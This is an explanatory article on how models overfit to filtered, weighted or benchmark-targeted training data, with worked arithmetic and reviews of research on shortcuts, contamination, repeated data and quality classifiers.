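# Overfitting to Optimised Training Data and How AI Models Fail to Generalise

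## What optimised training data is and how models overfit to it

Developers seldom train machine-learning models on examples they haven't selected or changed in some way. Optimised training data is data that a developer has chosen, weighted, collected or generated to raise a measured score. The target of the optimisation is the test, model or measure that produces the score. A model overfits to this data when it learns patterns that the optimisation introduced, so that it passes tests that resemble the data but fails on cases where the patterns no longer hold.

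Developers train large language models, the text-producing systems behind chat assistants, in several stages and optimise the data in each. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses broad text. Fine-tuning later uses smaller datasets of example prompts and responses to instil particular behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, appear in the training data.

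A benchmark, such as a set of a hundred arithmetic problems, is a controlled setting with a fixed family of tasks, complete instructions and a known way to score answers. Much of the work people give models, such as handling a month of a charity's correspondence, happens in open-ended settings, with no fixed list of tasks, incomplete instructions and no single rule for scoring success. The two settings usually differ in their distribution of examples, meaning how often each kind occurs. They also usually differ in how hard it is to achieve coverage, which is the share of the variety of examples met in use that a training set contains.

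### How developers optimise data

The simplest way to optimise training data is to select it. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes how developers build the large public collections of pretraining text. They start from an archive of web pages, extract the text, apply rough rules (dropping very short pages and pages with curly brackets, which suggest code) and remove duplicates. For some collections, they also run a classifier that separates high-quality text from average text.

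Weighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts. For example, a developer might raise the share of code in a pretraining mixture. Mansour and Heckel cite two methods that tune such shares to maximise performance on specific tasks.

Collecting means seeking new examples of a kind that should help. In active learning, for instance, an algorithm picks the examples whose labels look most useful, and people then label them. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) lists active learning among the situations in which training and test inputs follow different distributions.

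Developers can generate training data by having a model write it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 write step-by-step solutions to benchmark problems, then fine-tuned a smaller model on them. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is building tasks. The developer writes problems and a program that scores attempts, and so decides both what the model practises and what counts as success.

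There are good reasons for most of this, since raw web text is full of page fragments and three-word sentences. But even mild filtering leaves traces. Mansour and Heckel trained a small classifier to tell which of three similarly filtered collections a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When there were only two collections to choose from, two machine-learning researchers scored 63% and the classifier scored 88%. Such traces may be harmless, but they mean a dataset can contain patterns its makers would not notice by reading it.

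### Where the error comes from

The error that a model makes in use splits into three parts:

**error in use = training error + sampling gap + distribution gap**

Training error is the error on the examples the model trained on. The sampling gap is the difference between training error and the error on new examples from the same distribution. The distribution gap is the difference between the error on the training distribution and the error on the distribution met in use. The equation is true by definition, because the intermediate quantities cancel, but it is useful because the two gaps have different causes. Ordinary overfitting produces a large sampling gap, because the model has fitted chance features of the examples it saw. Overfitting to optimised data shows up in the distribution gap.

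*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) groups the sampling gap, which comes from finite samples, with the distribution gap, which comes from biased samples, and calls both estimation error. This grouping is standard, but it hides a practical difference. More data from the same source will shrink the sampling gap but not the distribution gap.

Developers usually guard against overfitting with a held-out split. They set aside a random portion of the data, train on the rest, and measure error on the held-out portion. Those examples came through the same filter as the others, so the result estimates error on the training distribution. It therefore reveals the sampling gap but not the distribution gap, which could be zero or fifty points without changing the held-out score. A larger split only estimates the same quantity more precisely. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting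 for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that cross-validation, which averages the error over several such splits, is biased when training and test inputs follow different distributions.

A small change in distribution can lower a model's accuracy by several points or more. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image source and the instructions to the people checking labels. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where chance could account for about one point.

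Recht and colleagues also considered whether scores dropped because researchers had spent a decade tuning their models on the original test images, an effect they call the adaptivity gap. If that were the cause, newer models should have lost more than older ones, but they lost less. The team could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images. They concluded that most of the drop came from a distribution gap. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the old test sets were still a fair guide to which model was better.

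That reassurance does not always hold. Mansour and Heckel trained one small language model on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of mostly educational and scientific text, and another on an equal mixture of seven collections. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. On unseen FineWeb-Edu text, the first model had a perplexity of 23.7 and the second 26.4. On unseen text from the mixture, the first had 40.6 and the second 31.6. Someone who chose between them using only held-out FineWeb-Edu text would have picked the worse model for the wider range of text.

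### Selection as reweighting

Suppose natural examples follow a distribution p(x), where x stands for a whole example, answer included. A filter keeps example x with probability w(x). The surviving data then follow a new distribution:

**q(x) = w(x) p(x) / Z, or q(x) ∝ w(x) p(x)**

Here Z is the average of w over the natural data, which is the share of examples kept. Weighting has the same form, with w(x) as the weight. Collecting data, generating data and building tasks fit the formula less well, because they can produce examples that never occur naturally.

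If w varies from one example to another, the data have a selection bias. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes every misleading correlation that sampling creates to this bias. Such a correlation gives the model a cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

In principle a developer can undo the distortion. Dividing each example's error by the probability that the filter kept it gives back the natural average:

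**average error on p = Z × average on q of [ error(x) / w(x) ]**

Importance weighting, a standard tool in statistics, gives an example ten times as much weight if the filter kept only one in ten of its kind. Much of the literature on it assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency but the right answer to a given input stays as likely as before. A filter that also looks at answers breaks that assumption, so x has to include the answer here.

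The developer has to know w, and usually nobody does when the data has passed through many heuristic filters. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that the method can be unstable in finite samples even with the right weights. The method also needs w(x) to be above zero for everything that occurs in use. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls this condition sufficient support, and notes that the estimates have high variance when the training data barely cover some region and that the method cannot be used unmodified when the data miss the region entirely.

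An experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created that situation on purpose. It kept only positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that do not. In the resulting training set of 4,038 reviews, every review that mentions ambiance is positive. Reweighting the reviews cannot change that, because the set contains no exceptions that could be given more weight.

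When a neural network is large enough to fit every training example, weighting the loss does not reliably correct a skew introduced by filtering the data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights made a difference early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the networks classified much as they would have without them. Their explanation is that a large network can get every training example right, which leaves no errors to trade against each other. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, and weighting the loss to compensate did not cancel it. A penalty on large parameter values restored some of the weights' influence.

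### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic of a milder filter on the same sort of task. Half the reviews are positive and half negative. A core feature, such as what the reviewer thought of the food, gives the right label 90% of the time, and a cue, such as whether the review mentions ambiance, gives it 60% of the time. Among reviews with the same label, whether the core feature is right doesn't depend on whether the cue is.

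Now a filter keeps every review for which the cue is right and about 3% of those for which it is wrong. Of 10,000 reviews, the cue is right for 6,000, all of which stay, and wrong for 4,000, of which about 122 stay. The cue is then right for 6,000 of the remaining 6,122 reviews, or 98%. The core feature is still right for 90% of them, because the filter didn't depend on it.

| Out of 1,000 reviews | Natural data | Filtered data |
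|---|---|---|
| Core feature and cue both right | 540 | 882 |
| Core feature right, cue wrong | 360 | 18 |
| Cue right, core feature wrong | 60 | 98 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 2 |

When signals are independent, the best classifier gives each one the weight ln(p/(1−p)), where p is how often it is right, and chooses the side with the larger total weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush. In the filtered data, the cue gets ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49 ≈ 3.9 and the core feature gets ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Because the cue has the larger weight, it decides the outcome whenever the two disagree, so the core feature never affects the outcome. On natural data, the cue would have got only ln(0.60/0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4.

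The classifier scores 98% on a held-out split and 60% on natural reviews. A classifier using only the core feature would have scored 90% on both. Training error is 2%, the sampling gap is roughly zero and the distribution gap is 38 points, which add up to the 40% error on natural reviews.

The classifier is the best one possible for the data it was given, and more data from the same filter would not change it. A less severe filter could have had the same effect, because the cue becomes more predictive than the core feature once the filter keeps fewer than one in six of the reviews for which the cue is wrong. The switch is abrupt with two yes-or-no features, but the decline would probably be more gradual with many. Real networks also tend to prefer simple cues, so they may do worse than calculated here.

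Importance weights would correct the problem in the example, but each of the 122 surviving exceptions would have to count about 33 times as much as an ordinary review, so 2% of the data would carry 40% of the weight. A few mislabelled reviews among the 122 would then do a lot of damage.

Outside of experiments, few people would deliberately filter by a cue, but they might well filter by something that correlates with it. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that shrink a dataset by scoring how difficult each example is. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird pictures in which the background is the cue, with 95% of waterbirds shown against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The researchers kept 40% of the pictures, trained a classifier, and recorded its accuracy on whichever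 combination of bird and background it handled worst. That accuracy was 58.2% with a random 40%. When difficulty was scored by the size of a trained model's errors, it was 30.2% with the easiest pictures and 74.6% with the most difficult. The easy pictures are mostly those where bird and background match.

The effect can also run in the opposite direction. On a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the same scoring method gave 79.0% for the easiest examples and 38.3% for the most difficult. The result depends on how difficulty correlates with the cue, which a developer who does not know about the cue cannot check.

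### Memorising, contamination and Goodhart's law

People use the word overfitting for several other problems, and they call for different remedies.

Memorising is the classic form of overfitting. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that successful image models could fit entirely random labels. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the models could only memorise individual examples. The same models generalised well when the labels were real. Memorising can also be harmless, or even useful for rare exceptions, because its effects often stay close to the memorised cases. When it does hurt, testing on a held-out split will usually reveal it. The classifier in the worked example memorised nothing and scored 98% on reviews it had never seen.

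Contamination raises a score because the training data include test items, with or without a misleading cue. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. Olmo's developers have since fixed this. The researchers also looked for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. No standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs they confirmed.

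Contamination can raise a model's accuracy on test items it has not seen, as well as on those it has. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat. They call this shallow generalisation, and it closely resembles the cue failure because the gain is limited to one distribution. However, the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark before fine-tuning and may have been unable to show a gain there, which weakens the comparison.

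Goodhart's law is the most general of these ideas. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes it as using a metric to improve a system until further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. The law also applies to citation counts and school examinations, which involve no training data. It describes an outcome with several possible causes, including a skewed dataset.

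*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models when the effect should be serious. In the model, the measure equals the true goal plus a discrepancy, and only the options that score highest on the measure are kept. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the measure loses its value very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, it can fail much sooner. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, keeping less than the top 49% may already be counter-productive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. A data filter that keeps the top few per cent of documents by a quality score is much stricter than either limit, but whether the result applies depends on how the score's errors are distributed, which developers rarely know.

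El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. The worked example is strong because switching from the core feature to the cue raises the held-out score from 90% to 98% but lowers accuracy on natural reviews from 90% to 60%.

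## Why training settles on the easiest pattern

In the restaurant-review example, the classifier followed the cue because the filter had made it more reliable than the core feature. In other cases, both features give the right answer on every training example, so a model could use either one, or a mixture, and get the same training error and held-out score. Which it uses depends on the training procedure and on how easily the model can learn each feature.

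### How one feature crowds out another

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss for classification and for predicting text is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With this loss, the force with which an example pushes up the model's score for the right answer is simple:

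**push from one example = 1 − p**

An example that the model gets right with 50% confidence has a push of 0.5. At 99% confidence, the push is 0.01.

Consider a very simple model that adds up evidence from a cue and a core feature, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. Both features are always right, but the cue is three times as large in the input, much as a background fills more of a picture than a bird does. The cue's weight grows three times as fast, because changing it has three times the effect on the score. Each unit of that weight also counts three times as much. The cue therefore contributes nine times as much as the core feature throughout training:

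| Total score | From the cue | From the core feature | Probability of right answer | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

The model learns the cue first, so little error remains to strengthen the core feature. The core feature reaches a score of 0.44 in the time it would have taken to reach 2.0 if the cue had been missing from the data. By then, the model follows the cue with 97% confidence when the two features disagree.

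Exceptions, the examples on which the cue is wrong, have a push close to 1 for as long as the model relies on the cue, so they keep strengthening the core feature. Filtering them out removes that correction.

The term gradient starvation comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed data where every example has one feature and only some have a second. The common feature slowed the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the analysis to features of unequal strength. It proves that when two features overlap slightly across examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained model's response to the weaker one. The proof is for a two-class task and networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their parameters.

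The same paper demonstrates the effect on a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. Penalising large outputs restored it, because the penalty limits how confident the model can become from the first feature it learns.

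### Shortcuts, simplicity bias and underspecification

Much of the vocabulary for this problem dates from 2020. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* popularised the term "shortcut" for a cue that works on the training distribution and held-out data but fails elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues used the term "underspecification" for the wider situation in which many models score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

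Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple patterns before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measured it on artificial data in which several features each predicted the label. It counted a feature as simpler if a classifier needed fewer straight pieces to use it well. The trained networks did no better than chance when the simplest feature was scrambled, but still performed perfectly when all the others were scrambled at once. This held for three types of network, and adding more of the complex features did not reduce the bias.

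That result is more extreme than the calculation above, in which the core feature kept a tenth of the influence, and it comes from data built to show the effect. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because researchers had no general definition of a feature. Researchers still have no agreed definition of a simple feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several candidates, including features that vary slowly across inputs, features that depend on only a few input dimensions, and features that a linear classifier can read from the network before training.

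Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, controlled two properties of features separately. Predictivity is how often a feature gives the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it. Their artificial data had a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but had a larger magnitude in the input. They compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier. When the difference in magnitude was large enough, networks with hidden layers relied mainly on the shortcut even though it was less predictive, and deeper networks relied on it more.

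Linear models showed little of this bias, probably because both features were sometimes wrong, so errors kept correcting the weights. In the calculation above, neither feature was ever wrong. Hermann and colleagues also found the bias in ResNet-18, a standard image network, when they drew the shortcut as a larger shape than the core feature. This may be one reason image models often rely on backgrounds.

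Predictivity and availability are partly related. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose. If that holds generally, a filter that strengthens a cue's correlation with the label makes the cue right more often and also leads the network to learn it sooner.

Simplicity bias is also part of why neural networks work at all. *Gradient Starvation* notes that ignoring weaker features can protect a model from ordinary overfitting if the same simple feature dominates in training and in use. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues found in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* that the patterns language models learn easily tend to help them generalise to unseen data, while more complex patterns do not.

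### Surface patterns and general rules in language models

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this answer: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The researchers built the question data so that the two rules always agreed, then tested the models on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", for which only the main-clause rule works.

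Researchers trained 50 models on each version of the data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of examples. Every model scored 100% on held-out questions of the same kind as the training data. On the test sentences, every model whose accuracy had settled scored about 100% or about 0%. On some mixtures of data, models trained with different seeds learned opposite rules, even though their held-out scores were identical.

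Whether the models learned the main-clause rule depended on a second task in the training data, which was to copy a statement. All 50 models failed to learn the rule when none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", but most learned it when every statement had one. Such clauses separate a subject from its verb, so tracking nearby words is no longer an efficient way to predict the text. The models needed no extra question examples, so data outside a task can determine which rule a model learns for it.

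When the copied statements had fewer than five sentence structures, models memorised those structures and could not handle new ones. With about 5 to 20, accuracy on the test sentences swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, the models settled on a general rule. But when 99% of the copied statements had no middle clause, greater variety in the remaining 1% made models settle on the wrong rule. Training data therefore has to include cases where the rules give different results, and counting distinct structures does not show whether it does. The models were tiny, with a 72-word vocabulary, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger ones.

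*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a May 2026 blog post by Wen, Wu and colleagues, provides some evidence of similar competition in large models. They tested saved copies of open models from different points in pretraining. In one test, a model is given sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly over pretraining.

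Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which one dominates. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training on text selected to favour one behaviour or the other, and could stabilise the model in either. Their tests are small and designed to elicit the shallow behaviour, and a model that failed one often passed another, so the swings in its results do not show that its abilities as a whole rise and fall. Unlike Qin and colleagues' models, Olmo 3 could do the task all along, or nearly so, but it varied in whether it used that ability when an easier pattern was present.

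### Benchmark Shadows

In *Benchmark Shadows* (April 2026), Zou, Wang and colleagues from the phone maker Vivo and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried to isolate the effect of narrowed data on a language model. They argue that training on data aligned with benchmarks raises scores on narrow tests while limiting wider ability, and that losing diversity in the data does more lasting damage than repeating examples.

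The experiment trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on about 1.2 trillion tokens, under four conditions:

- **Baseline:** broad data with duplicates removed.
- **Learning rate:** the same data, but the size of the training steps stayed high instead of shrinking over time.
- **Repetition:** in the first half of training, a random 10% of the data repeated ten times, with the other 90% discarded.
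- **Rewriting:** in the first half, text that another language model had rewritten into common forms. It put prose into very simple words and converted code to JavaScript, but left exercises unchanged.

The second half of training used the baseline data in both narrowed conditions, so the researchers could see whether any effect lasted.

They looked for effects in the model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that transform signals inside each layer. A matrix amplifies its input more in some directions than in others. The squares of these amplifications form its spectrum. In trained networks, the large values in the spectrum tend to thin out according to a power law:

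**frequency of strength λ ∝ λ^(−α)**

With α = 2, doubling the strength makes it a quarter as common. With α = 6, it becomes one sixty-fourth as common. A low α means that a few directions dominate the matrix, while a high α means that few directions stand out. Zou and colleagues treat values from 2 to 6 as a sign of a well-trained matrix and report the percentage of matrices in that range:

| Condition | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 60,000 | Step 72,000 (end) |
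|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.7 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
| Learning rate | 57.6 | 57.6 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Repetition | 79.9 | 81.7 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Rewriting | 77.2 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

The narrowed phase ended at about step 36,000. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model recovered from repetition but not fully from rewriting.

The final gap between rewriting and the baseline is 1.4 percentage points. All the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers out of 224, which would be seven matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. On that count, the gap is three matrices. The baseline lost seven matrices between step 20,000 and the end, although its data did not change. Zou and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds, so we cannot tell whether a gap of three matrices is more than chance. Rewriting was below the baseline at all four of these checkpoints, which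 is some evidence of a real difference, but successive checkpoints of one run are not independent.

The repetition result is also hard to reconcile with their interpretation. The model trained with repetition finished 2.7 points above the baseline, so if a higher percentage means a better model, repetition helped more than rewriting hurt. Another of the paper's measures, which tracks how many directions a matrix uses, still fluctuated markedly after repetition at the end of training, so the recovery looks less complete than the percentages suggest.

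Changing only the learning rate lowered the final figure by 17.4 points, about twelve times the effect of rewriting. The data can still affect a statistic this sensitive to the training schedule, but a difference of a point or two is weak evidence about what a model learned.

The larger problem is that the paper reports no task scores for any of the four conditions, so it does not show that the rewritten-data model generalised worse than the others, or that either narrowed condition raised a benchmark score. Neither narrowed condition targeted a benchmark. Both imitate side effects of optimising data, and the rewriting did not change the exercises, which are probably the part of the data most like a benchmark.

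The paper also reports task scores in two other parts. One compares finished image-and-text models from different developers. AndesVL scored 96 on reading documents, about level with Qwen3-VL's 95.3, but 27.1 on a mathematics benchmark where Qwen3-VL scored 51.6. Narrow training data might produce such uneven scores, but the models differ in many other ways, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. The percentage of matrices in range is nearly the same for both models, at 69.6 for AndesVL and 69.05 for Qwen3-VL.

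The other comparison removed duplicated instructions from a training set. Average scores rose in four of five categories, but the percentage of matrices in range fell from 61.6 to 58.9, a larger fall than rewriting produced. This is the paper's only controlled comparison that reports both measures. Zou and colleagues take the result as a limitation of model-wide averages and put more weight on differences between layers. Wen and colleagues had little success with related statistics based on a model's activations and gradients. Even with the best layer chosen for each statistic, average correlations with generalisation were 0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.4 for random numbers treated in the same way.

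The hypothesis may still be right. Qin and colleagues' grammar experiments tested models on a task and showed that a lack of variety in the training data can change which rule a model learns. *Benchmark Shadows* does not establish that the same thing happened to its model, or that the damage would persist if the model were trained on broad data again.

### When repetition does harm

Its repetition condition may also have been too mild to support a comparison. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens. Typically, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a repeated subset. The experiments varied the size of the subset, and therefore the number of repeats, and measured loss on unrepeated text.

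Repeating a subset of the training data did the most damage when the number of repeats was moderate. A few repeats or a very large number did little. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half that size. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this middle range the model can memorise the subset, but only by using much of its capacity. A larger subset is too big to memorise, and a much smaller one takes little capacity.

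In that worst case, the subset held about 100 million tokens, or one for every eight parameters. The repeated subset in *Benchmark Shadows* held about 60 billion tokens, or 100 for every parameter, which its model could not have memorised. That model's apparent recovery may therefore be weak evidence of what happens at the most harmful level of repetition.

Hernandez and colleagues also found that repeating training data damaged copying, a general skill, more than it damaged average prediction. They tested this by giving models the first paragraph of a *Harry Potter* book 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as models a third of their size, although their overall loss was no worse than that of models 15% smaller. Induction heads, the parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of a word and predict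 what followed it, had also deteriorated. After fine-tuning, models pretrained on repeated data did worse than models pretrained on unique data, and worse than models trained from scratch.

These results matter for optimised data because developers often repeat text they consider high quality. Hernandez and colleagues warn in particular about repeating Wikipedia and books. Memorising the repeated text causes the damage, even without a misleading cue, and the model also gets worse on text that was not repeated in training.

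### Hyperfitting

Extreme overfitting can also improve a model on some measures. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, fine-tuned pretrained language models on 2,000 short passages of fiction, going through them 20 times until training loss was close to zero. They then had the models continue 300 passages from Wikipedia, news and fiction, always taking the most probable next token. Models used in this way usually fall into repetition. Human judges compared each continuation with the original text. For passages of 256 tokens including the opening, these are the percentages of continuations that the judges rated at least as good as the original:

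| Model | Before, most probable token | Before, with random sampling | Hyperfitted, most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 4.9 | 21.1 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because people normally use some random sampling to avoid repetition. Llama 3.1 gained 4.4 points in that comparison, but it did not improve on passages half as long. TinyLlama improved in both comparisons.

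The hyperfitted models did much worse on perplexity, the standard measure. Llama 3.1's perplexity on the test passages rose from 13 to 103, because the model put most of its probability on one token even when the original text continued differently. But the models rarely copied from the fine-tuning data. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with it, and preventing the models from copying longer sequences made little difference to the ratings.

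Carlsson and colleagues suggest that hyperfitting, or fine-tuning a model to very low training loss, teaches it to rank acceptable tokens highest using knowledge it already has from pretraining, but they do not claim to have established why hyperfitting works. The subject of the fine-tuning text was a poor guide to where the model improved. Llama 3.1 hyperfitted on news did better at continuing fiction than the version hyperfitted on fiction, by 59.3% to 41.0%.

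A large sampling gap on one measure can therefore occur alongside better results on another. But the judges rated how well a text read, and a model could do well on that while relying on a cue. Testing whether a model relies on a cue requires cases where the cue and the intended feature lead to different answers, as in Qin and colleagues' test sentences.

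## Selecting pretraining text to match a test

A public collection of web text can contain 24 trillion tokens, too many for people to read, so developers use automatic scores to decide which documents a model trains on. They often choose between scoring methods by training models on the text each method selects and comparing their benchmark results. After many such choices, the training data can become fitted to the benchmarks, even if nobody intended this.

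### What quality classifiers keep

Some of the web collections that Mansour and Heckel describe went through a quality classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains how developers build one. They train it to tell documents from a carefully curated source apart from a large set of ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page by how likely the page is to belong to the curated set, and the developers keep a fixed share of the highest-scoring pages. That share is often small, such as the top 10% in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026).

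The choice of curated documents therefore determines what counts as quality. DCLM-Baseline, one of the strongest public filters, uses answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, together with OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written examples for training assistants. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes the different method behind FineWeb-Edu, in which a large language model rates a sample of documents from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learns to reproduce the ratings with little enough compute to score the whole collection. The paper warns that people with an agenda could exploit weaknesses in such classifiers to get their pages into training data.

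*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) includes a manual review of the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples from each of its classifiers. The top samples were well structured and full of knowledge, and the bottom ones were poorly written or uninformative. This is reassuring about the extremes, but it doesn't show how well the classifiers separate documents near a filter's cut-off, which differ much less.

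This kind of filtering usually raises benchmark scores. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers* reports that, for billion-parameter models trained on text in English and 20 other languages, classifier-selected text gave better results than text filtered only by rules, even when the classifier had learned from English alone. But the gains can be uneven. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictive Data Selection* that FineWeb-Edu's filter clearly improved results on exam-style tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions, but made little difference to tests of language understanding.

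### How benchmarks become the target

Suppose a team has five candidate filters for its pretraining text. It trains a small model on the output of each, compares the models on a dozen benchmarks and keeps the winner. It then does the same for the filter's cut-off, the rules for removing duplicates and the share of code. Each decision is sensible, but together they fit the dataset to those dozen benchmarks.

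*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by a team at Apple, points out that DCLM-Baseline's developers created it by trying various sets of good examples and testing them against benchmarks. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a more systematic version, in which developers train a model on candidate examples and use them to teach the classifier only if the model improves significantly. The feedback continues after pretraining. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions that developers use the same benchmarks to monitor training and choose between saved copies of the model.

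Shum and colleagues put benchmark feedback into the score of every document. They took six Llama models, whose average results on 12 benchmarks they knew, and measured how well each model predicted the text of 900,000 web documents. They then scored each document as follows:

**score = share of model pairs in which the model with the better benchmark average also predicts the document better**

Six models make 15 pairs, so a document that puts 12 of them in the right order scores 0.8. Shum and colleagues trained a fast classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring documents and 200,000 of the lowest, then used it to pick 10% of a larger collection. Billion-parameter models trained on this selection scored 3.1 points higher on 15 benchmarks than models trained on a random 10%. Benchmark results are the method's only information about what makes a document useful, although the selected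 documents need not resemble benchmark questions.

### Benchmark-targeted ranking

The Apple team wanted to know what would happen if developers named their target openly. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, has four steps:

1. **Embed.** A language model converts each benchmark example, with its answer, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It does the same for a sample of 10 million web documents. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings.
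2. **Rank.** For each benchmark example, the method sorts the sampled documents from most to least similar. A document's score is the best rank it achieves for any example.
3. **Train a classifier.** A simple, fast classifier learns to predict from a document's words and word pairs whether it belongs to the top 10% of the sample.
4. **Filter.** The classifier scores the full collection, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of all tokens.

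The last step sets w(x) to zero for most of the collection, so importance weighting cannot undo it.

The ranking step places documents that are very close to one example above documents that are fairly close to many. To reach the top tenth, a document had to be among the 200 or so nearest, out of 10 million, to at least one of the team's more than 14,000 examples. When the team instead averaged each document's closeness over all the examples, the trained model's average score on the targeted tests fell from 62.2 to 58.2. Even the highest-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to their nearest example, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so most were related text rather than copies.

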